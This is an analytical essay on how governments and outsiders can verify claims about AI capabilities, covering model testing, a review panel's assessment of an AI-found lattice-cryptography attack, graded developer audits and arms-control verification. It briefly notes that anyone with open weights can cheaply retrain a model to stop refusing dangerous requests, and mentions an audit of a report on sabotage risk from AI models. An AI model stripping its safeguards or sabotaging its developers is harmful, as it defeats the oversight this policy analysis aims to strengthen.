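Open-weight models are the easiest to check. The developer can't see the testers' questions, and testers can also retrain a model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, which *Demonstrating Restraint* notes is cheap for anyone who has the weights. They then know what a criminal or an army could get out of the model, but not how many chips the developer has or whether it has kept a better model for itself.

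A developer that offers a model only as a paid service can see testers' questions, change the model overnight or close their accounts. A low score may also reflect a safeguard rather than a lack of ability. Testers can therefore establish a lower bound on such a model's abilities, but not an upper bound.

Outsiders can't test an unreleased or military system unless its owner lets them, so they have to rely on spies, indirect evidence such as chip purchases, or something the system has produced. A system's output can be very good evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that researchers had found using the restricted model Mythos Preview. The attack targets HAWK, a method of signing digital messages. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that this attack was extremely easy to verify. It ran in a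 few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone with the code could check, without access to the model, whether it recovered the secret keys.

Working code proves that an attack works, but it doesn't show how much of the attack the AI found by itself, how many attempts failed or how much the search cost. An official who wants to know whether a rival's AI could find another attack next month needs those facts too.

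### Who could do the checking?

| Checker | Access to a rival's AI | Skill | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | High | Low | Days |
| Government institutes | Released models, and others by agreement | High, but staff are scarce | Independent of the developer, but not of their own government | Weeks |
| Private auditors | Whatever the developer agrees to | Varies | Depends on who pays | Probably weeks or months |
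| Expert panels | Whatever the claimant shares | Very high in one field | Members may have a stake in the result | Days or weeks |
| Intelligence agencies | Some hidden systems and sites | Better on sites than on models | Serve one government | Often months or years |
| International inspectors | Whatever a treaty allows | Would have to be built up | Potentially the highest | None exist for AI |

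A competitor can sometimes check a claim well. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models, and two other OpenAI models more vulnerable to misuse. A company is more believable when it says a competitor did better than when it praises itself. But both companies had agreed to the tests, and a foreign rival might not agree to them.

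Government institutes have done the most useful work on Chinese models so far. Of the checkers listed, only intelligence agencies can look for what a rival hides, but they can also overlook public information. According to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*, Senator Mark Warner said DeepSeek's January 2025 release caught American agencies "off guard". DeepSeek had published a detailed report on the underlying model a month earlier, so the agencies may have lacked attention or expertise more than access.

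### A fast check: the lattice papers

In late 2026 Anthropic used several of these checkers in its work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. An unreleased Claude model had found a new attack on some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption if anyone builds a large enough one. Both standards rely on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

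Anthropic sent its results to several cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. The same day, a new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel had 21 members, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The assessment found that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard and advised organisations to keep adopting both.

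Computers had already checked the proofs line by line in the programming language Lean, so the panel did not have to look for mathematical errors. Even without such help, open review can be fast. TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* reports that Shanghai researcher Yilei Chen published a more alarming attack on lattices in April 2024, and experts found the error in eight days. fprox (2026), in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, describes a similar claim that went online in August 2026. Critics had refuted it by mid-month.

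The panel's harder job was to work out what a correct result meant. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but experts still have to check that the theorem states the right thing. Knodel (2026) similarly argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a verified proof does not by itself establish what a result means for security.

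In this case the answer depended on how the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards use lattices. Their keys consist of blocks, and the new attack improves relative to older ones as each block gets larger. But both standards keep every block the same size and add more blocks for more security. The panel, which used AI models to help with the estimate, thought that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations (a number with more than 300 digits) would be far too few to break the weakest versions.

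NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) presented the same figure as the number of quantum bits the attacker's computer would need, which is a different quantity. The practical conclusion was the same, but the same mistake with a smaller number could easily have misled people.

The panel was not fully independent. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky, works at IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. In such a specialised field, the people best able to judge an algorithm often helped to design it. However, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached the same conclusion, and the papers were public, so other cryptographers could challenge the panel's reasoning.

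On 3 December NIST, which sets American civilian standards for cryptography, reaffirmed its confidence in its post-quantum standards. NIST also promised to retire older methods earlier, but gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. The statement names no algorithms and gives no technical details (Soghoian 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*), so readers who want reasons have to go to the panel.

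While the panel worked in private, rumours spread that AI had broken the internet's encryption. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, said publicly that the major cryptocurrencies were safe. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he then asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". A one-line notice that the results affected no system in use might have prevented much of the alarm without revealing the attack.

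### The findings that stayed secret

Two days after Anthropic published, the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that weaken some encryption. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* quotes the NSA's warning of "a significant threat". In a second statement, the NSA and two other bodies said the threat was not yet immediate and widespread.

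On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

Outsiders could check almost none of this. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to more information if they spoke. Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* quotes Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC calling the discovery "new" and "valid". A second government's statement adds some support, but Whitehouse gave no evidence, and the NCSC is a close ally of the NSA.

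Companies' actions are probably better evidence than officials' statements. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, brought its deadline for replacing older encryption forward from 2029 to 2027. Google and Mozilla announced they would move away from a widely used older method, according to Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Companies seldom speed up expensive engineering work because of a rumour, but these actions show only that the companies believed the claim.

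The faster migration is easy to defend even if the secret claim is exaggerated. Organisations would eventually have had to replace the old methods anyway because of quantum computers, so the main loss would come from hurrying, and L in the decision model is small.

The NSA's reported request for a pause is much harder to judge. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. Head Topics describes a narrower request, to do the work only in small teams that coordinate with the NSA. The companies seem to be continuing their research, and they argued that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

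That argument is a claim about rivals' AI, and the companies offered no evidence for it. A pause makes more sense if foreign laboratories are years from finding the same weaknesses, since the research could leak to them before they find the weaknesses themselves, but if they are weeks away, defenders need the results quickly. Outsiders don't know which is true, and the companies and the NSA may not know either.

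Outsiders can partly check a secret claim. Two members of Congress had asked for a classified briefing with the companies and several agencies, which would help more if lawmakers could bring their own cryptographers. A company can also publish a hash, a string of characters computed from a document, and release the document later to prove that it had not changed the claim. It has to add random characters to the document before computing the hash, so that others can't work out the text early. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, posted a hash of the lattice paper's title without adding any, and somebody had worked out the title by the next morning.

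All of these claims were about the companies' own discoveries. Anthropic gave reviewers two weeks with its results, which a rival with something to hide would not do. But to officials in Beijing, the American announcements were claims about a rival's AI. The officials could check the lattice proofs in Lean themselves, but they could only guess what the NSA had learned from the secret findings, and they might reasonably have assumed the worst.

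### Graded audits of AI developers

Private auditors already examine companies' secret accounts and publish conclusions that investors use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want something similar for the safety and security claims of AI developers. Most outside evaluators currently get only the access that ordinary customers have. The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how much an audit has established:

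| Level | What the auditors do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Check mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on the company's information | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Examine risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Examine the company more fully and take less on trust | Not yet feasible |
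| AAL-4 | Rule out any important deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

In one of the first AAL-1 audits, METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. At higher levels, auditors would also interview a company's staff and examine how it trains models and allocates computing power. They might read the most sensitive documents only on the company's premises, or use an AI to summarise material that the company can't share directly.

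An auditor who already knew Anthropic's models could have quickly tested the claim behind the US government's order of June 2026. A claim that a rival is about to catch up is harder to check, because the rival may be trying to deceive the auditors. Ruling out deception would take an audit close to AAL-4.

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing and governments to set the rules. They think governments struggle to recruit enough specialists or keep up with new models. Several of them work for organisations that already evaluate AI and might gain from more auditing. Their point about staffing is still plausible, but a government can demand documents and has other powers that a private auditor lacks.

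### Why rivals bluff and hide

A weak rival may exaggerate its abilities to deter an attack, as Khrushchev did with his missiles, or to attract investment, while a strong one may hide them because a visible advance could invite export controls, theft or sabotage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists concealing AGI facilities among the ways to protect them from attack. But concealment also makes it harder to convince anyone that the work inside is harmless.

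Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an arms agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but that inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side attack. If one state needs more inspection to be reassured than the other can safely allow, they can't agree, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that cheating gains a state 10 if nobody notices and costs it 40 if inspectors catch it. It will then comply if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. The agreement is worth 12 to each state, but inspection also exposes secrets, and the cost of this rises with the chance of catching a cheat:

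| Cost of exposed secrets for each 10 points of detection | Most detection a state will accept | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | Yes, between 20% and 40% |
| 8 | 15% | No |
| 4 | 30% | Yes, between 20% and 30% |

The top row might describe missile silos, which inspectors can count from outside. The middle row is closer to AI. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so closely mixed. Inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to learn anything useful. The bottom row shows why methods that reveal less are worth developing. If such a method halved the harm from inspection, the two sides could reach an agreement that was impossible before, without trusting each other more.

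Vaynman and Volpe would rather make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies with common standards that others can verify, such as separate hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from valuable markets. But the Pentagon's push to adopt the newest commercial models makes military and civilian AI harder to tell apart. A state could also cheat by running military software on civilian machines, so somebody would still have to check those machines.

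### Can a country prove that its AI lacks an ability?

A country can prove that its AI has an ability by showing the result, but it can't prove in the same way that its AI lacks one. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. The United States could promise to build only systems that lack the most threatening abilities, such as designing new weapons. Rivals would then have to believe that the systems they know about lack these abilities and that there are no other systems.

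Rivals would find it hard to justify believing that an American model lacks a capability, or that no hidden system has it. A model may fail a test only because the testers used the wrong prompt, and the tools for stronger tests are still immature. American companies would also want to keep their methods secret from the inspectors. Even after a convincing test, someone could cheaply retrain the model. To rule out hidden systems, rivals might need to track large amounts of computing power across the United States, which few American officials would welcome.

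An AI without any obvious military skills could still do general scientific research that leads to a weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits. Special hardware might one day stop chips from running forbidden systems, but *Demonstrating Restraint* cites an estimate that it could take several years to develop.

If proof is unavailable, a country can try to show its intentions by accepting a financial cost. Spending money does not work well, because a country that planned to dominate its rivals would also be willing to pay. It would gain even more than a peaceful country from avoiding an attack while it prepared. A deposit would be better, because the country would lose it only by breaking its promise. But an aggressive country might expect to gain more from domination than the deposit was worth.

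Even so, weaker evidence may be enough if rivals doubt that the United States will get such an overwhelming advantage.

### Verifying an international agreement

An agreement to limit AI would need some of the same evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, which it describes as difficult. It also discusses limits on the equipment that connects chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Some of the mechanisms will be ready in time only if research on them starts early. The paper warns that making verification secure against a highly capable AI may be very difficult.

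| Part of a verification system | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing released models | Government institutes that do it regularly | Tests that both countries accept |
| Auditing developers | A few AAL-1 audits | Accredited auditors and ways to detect deception |
| Tracking chips | Export records and Nvidia's new location system | A count that includes smuggled and Chinese-made chips |
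| Checking what chips are doing | Data centres' own records | Tamper-resistant hardware that protects secrets |
| Inspecting sites | Experience from nuclear treaties | A treaty, inspectors and rules about what they may see |
| Ruling out hidden systems | Intelligence | Any reliable method |

Governments could fund much of the missing research before they agree on a treaty. Counting chips looks like the best place to start, because chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make. A count would show how much computing power a rival could use, but not how well the rival was using it.

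### Can anyone trust the checkers?

One objection is that the companies under review will capture their auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed huge frauds, and warn about auditors who earn most of their money from a few large clients. AI has only a few leading developers, and evaluators already depend on them for access and sometimes for funding. Brundage and colleagues suggest public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that can ban bad auditors. Accounting adopted stricter rules after Enron but still struggles with conflicts of interest, so these measures would probably reduce the problem without solving it.

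Another protection is to have claims checked by groups with opposed interests, such as the rival armed services during the missile gap. Governments could ask a sceptical team to review any claim about a rival's AI that would justify a large purchase or restriction.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues say that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each one to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. This works when a developer reports its changes, but a government assessing a rival that doesn't can only date its finding and plan to check again. The CIRG panel expected researchers to improve the lattice attack soon, so it limited its reassuring verdict to "at present".

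The most cynical objection is that assurance is propaganda. A company can advertise its AI's power with a frightening discovery and its safety with a clean audit. Governments can also quote selectively. In December, an official could have quoted the NSA's two statements to cause either alarm or calm. CIRG asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Publishing all of this would make it harder for a company to show only its successes.

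Full reporting would not persuade a government that distrusts the checker. Chinese officials are more likely to accept evidence they can check themselves, as they can with the lattice proofs. Testers of open-weight models could offer similar evidence by publishing their code, settings and retired questions, so that people in Beijing could repeat the tests.
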